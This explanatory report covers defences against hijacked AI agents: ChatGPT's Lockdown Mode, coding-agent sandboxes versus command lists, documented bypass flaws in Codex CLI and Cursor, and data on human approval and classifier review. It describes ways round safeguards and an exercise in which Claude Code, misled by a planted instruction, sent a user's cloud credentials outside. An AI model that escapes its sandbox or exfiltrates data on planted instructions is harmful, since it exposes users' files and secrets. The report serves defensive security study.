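Google limits its agent while it works, whereas Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, turns off ChatGPT's agent and most other features that contact the outside world. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI describes the mode as protection for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

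Ordinary code enforces all of the following limits.

| Function | In Lockdown Mode | Route it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date | Live requests to an attacker's site |
| Images | None from the web, and perhaps none in ordinary answers | Image addresses that carry data |
| Agent mode and deep research | Off | Anything these could send or request while working |
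| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | No network access | Programs that send data out |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though the user can still upload files | Download requests that carry data |

OpenAI says that with browsing restricted in this way, no live requests leave the network it controls. If so, the restriction removes the threat of data theft through browsing, because even an attacker who dictates everything ChatGPT writes can't make it contact an outside site. Willison approves of the mode because its limits don't depend on the judgment of an AI system that an attacker could mislead. He adds that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect data from a determined attacker.

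OpenAI makes a weaker claim about the product as a whole. Its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, acknowledges that data could still leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. On personal accounts, the mode blocks both live access to outside services and changes made through apps when they conflict with its protections. In a company's managed workspace, the administrator decides which apps stay on. OpenAI advises administrators to let an app write only if they are confident that an attacker can't see the result. For example, a comment in a shared document can leak data to an outsider who can open the document.

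The mode has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user can also turn the mode off for a single chat with two clicks, so an attacker might use a planted instruction to persuade them to. Even with the mode on, a stored page or an uploaded file can make ChatGPT give a false answer.

Lockdown Mode doesn't help someone who wants an agent to book a flight. For Atlas, OpenAI recommends the milder restriction of running the agent logged out of the user's accounts whenever the task allows. A logged-out agent can't read the user's inbox, even if a web page contains instructions to do so, but it also can't answer an email. The protection ends for any site the user signs in to during the task. OpenAI also advises users to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to take whatever action their emails require, though it acknowledges that narrower requests make attacks harder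 without preventing them.

### Sandboxes and command lists

Coding agents are easier to confine than browser agents because much of their work happens in one folder. Developers confine them with a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files a program can change and which connections it can make. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the agent read files but change only those in the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Zed, a code editor, has similar default limits.

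Within these limits, the agent can work without asking permission for each command. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, and Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

A list of approved commands is an older way to reduce interruptions. The editor runs listed commands without asking and requests approval for the rest, but the list doesn't limit what those commands can do. If the user has only a list, an attacker can use any command on it, and one that runs Python programs can do almost anything the user can do. A working sandbox prevents changes to files outside the project, even if the attacker writes every command.

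Cursor therefore describes its settings for running commands automatically, including the list, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox instead of a much more detailed list.

An agent in a sandbox without network access can't install a software library or look something up online unless the user makes an exception, and each exception may reopen a route for sending out stolen data. Isolation can also hide the agent from defenders. Anthropic runs the code of its office agent Cowork in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and found that companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve records of events afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

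The agent can also damage the project, or write harmful code there that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Zed blocks one such route. Its agent can request extra permissions from the user, but it can never request permission to write to the folder that holds the project's version history, because files there can cause commands to run outside the sandbox.

### Two guarantees that failed

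Codex CLI is the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. Its sandbox was supposed to let the agent write only in the folder where the user started the session. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the sandbox in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead treat a folder named by the model as the permitted one. The agent could then change files and run commands wherever the Codex program had permission. The flaw did not affect the block on network access.

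The design relied on the false assumption that only the user could set the boundary. A database that accepts the user's name from the model has the same problem. Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session, regardless of what the model writes. CIRCL's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025) dates OpenAI's advisory to 19 September 2025 and credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the flaw.

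NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* explains that the Cursor flaw let certain commands built into the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) run without being on the command list and without the user's approval. These commands could change settings that affect how other, trusted commands behave. Cursor had assumed that every command with a harmful effect would go through the check against the list. Users of the list also had to assume that an approved command would do the same thing regardless of what the agent had done before it.

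The fix in Cursor 2.3 addresses the first assumption by requiring approval for any command it can't classify, according to *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026). The second assumption is a weakness of lists in general, and Cursor's new guidelines discourage people from using them. Lisichkin's firm, Pillar Security, reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor acknowledged a "systemic issue" the next month and released the fix in January 2026.

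Under CVSS 4.0, the Codex flaw scores 8.6 and the Cursor flaw 7.2. Both have high ratings for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the difference comes from how hard each flaw is to exploit and whether anyone is known to have done so.

### What a boundary needs

Other coding and office agents have had similar failures. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) records an earlier way around Cursor's list, and Rapid7 describes a 2026 flaw in Cursor's sandbox on Macs. Anthropic describes two failures in its own products.

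| Product | Assumption that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's command list, before version 1.3 | The check finds every command inside a longer one. | Cursor corrected the check. |
| Cursor's sandbox on Macs, before version 3.0.0 | No other program will act for the agent outside the sandbox. With two container tools installed, the agent could reach the user's home folder. | Cursor closed this route. |
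| Claude Code, three reports up to January 2026 | Nothing from a project takes effect before the user agrees to trust its folder. | Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it processes the project's settings. |
| Claude Cowork | Data sent to Anthropic's own servers is safe, even though an attacker can have an account there. | Software in the virtual machine rejects requests that lack the session's own access token. |

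These cases suggest that a boundary holds against a hijacked agent only if the model can't redefine it, the agent can't bypass it, and the actions it allows are harmless even when combined.

The first condition is the easiest to check, because a developer can trace where each setting comes from. It also covers exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, and Anthropic warns that persuasive text or a careless approval can let a command run without those limits. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant an exception. But the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control software out. The code that the agent runs stayed in the virtual machine, and Anthropic says the change had little effect on security.

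The second condition is harder to check because it depends on what else is on the computer. The Mac flaw affected only users who had installed particular tools, so a test on a clean machine would have missed it. The Teams service in EchoLeak was a similar gap.

The third condition quickly becomes impossible to check case by case. If an agent may use 20 different commands, there are $20^5 = 3.2$ million possible sequences of five, before counting different arguments. Order matters because one command can change what a later one does. After the Cowork incident, Anthropic concluded that allowing a web domain means allowing every function an agent can reach through it.

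Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ariel Fogel, also of Pillar Security, says sandboxes, command lists and manual review are among the controls that worked for people but can fail for agents. He wants more monitoring that can stop an agent at machine speed. Lisichkin would abolish the lists and let agents run any command in isolation. The evidence favours sandboxes over lists but doesn't show that sandboxes are reliable. Each known sandbox hole had a specific fix, whereas checking more commands can't make an approved command safe in every context.

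Pillar has continued to find flaws in coding agents. In August 2026, Lisichkin published an account of how a GitHub issue on Google's Gemini CLI led to the compromise of a Google Cloud project.

### How much human approval helps

When software can't tell a wanted action from an unwanted one, developers usually have it ask the user. This can stop an obvious hijack, such as an attempt to email the user's resignation to the chief executive, because anyone who read the request would refuse it.

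People see many permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, which doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because its commands were clearly dangerous. The testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's published totals break down as follows.

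| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

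Developers may be more careful with real projects than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. But many developers have turned off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more. They watch for trouble instead of checking each step, which becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or several agents run at once.

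In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in an October update it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In an independent evaluation, three Claude models in auto mode had each faced 720 hijacking attempts, and none succeeded. But the attacks had been optimised against an older model and succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no extra safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode's classifier adds. The classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research in a tougher, direct test after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

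Users who read requests carefully can also approve a harmful one if it doesn't show what it will do. In the Cursor flaw, an approved command that looked harmless could do harm because of settings the user never saw. The attacker may also deceive the user directly. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary steps, an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

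The model had little basis for refusing the instruction, because it came from its own user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this case, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where the agent can't read them. Asking the user for approval would help only if they noticed the instruction they had just been tricked into giving.
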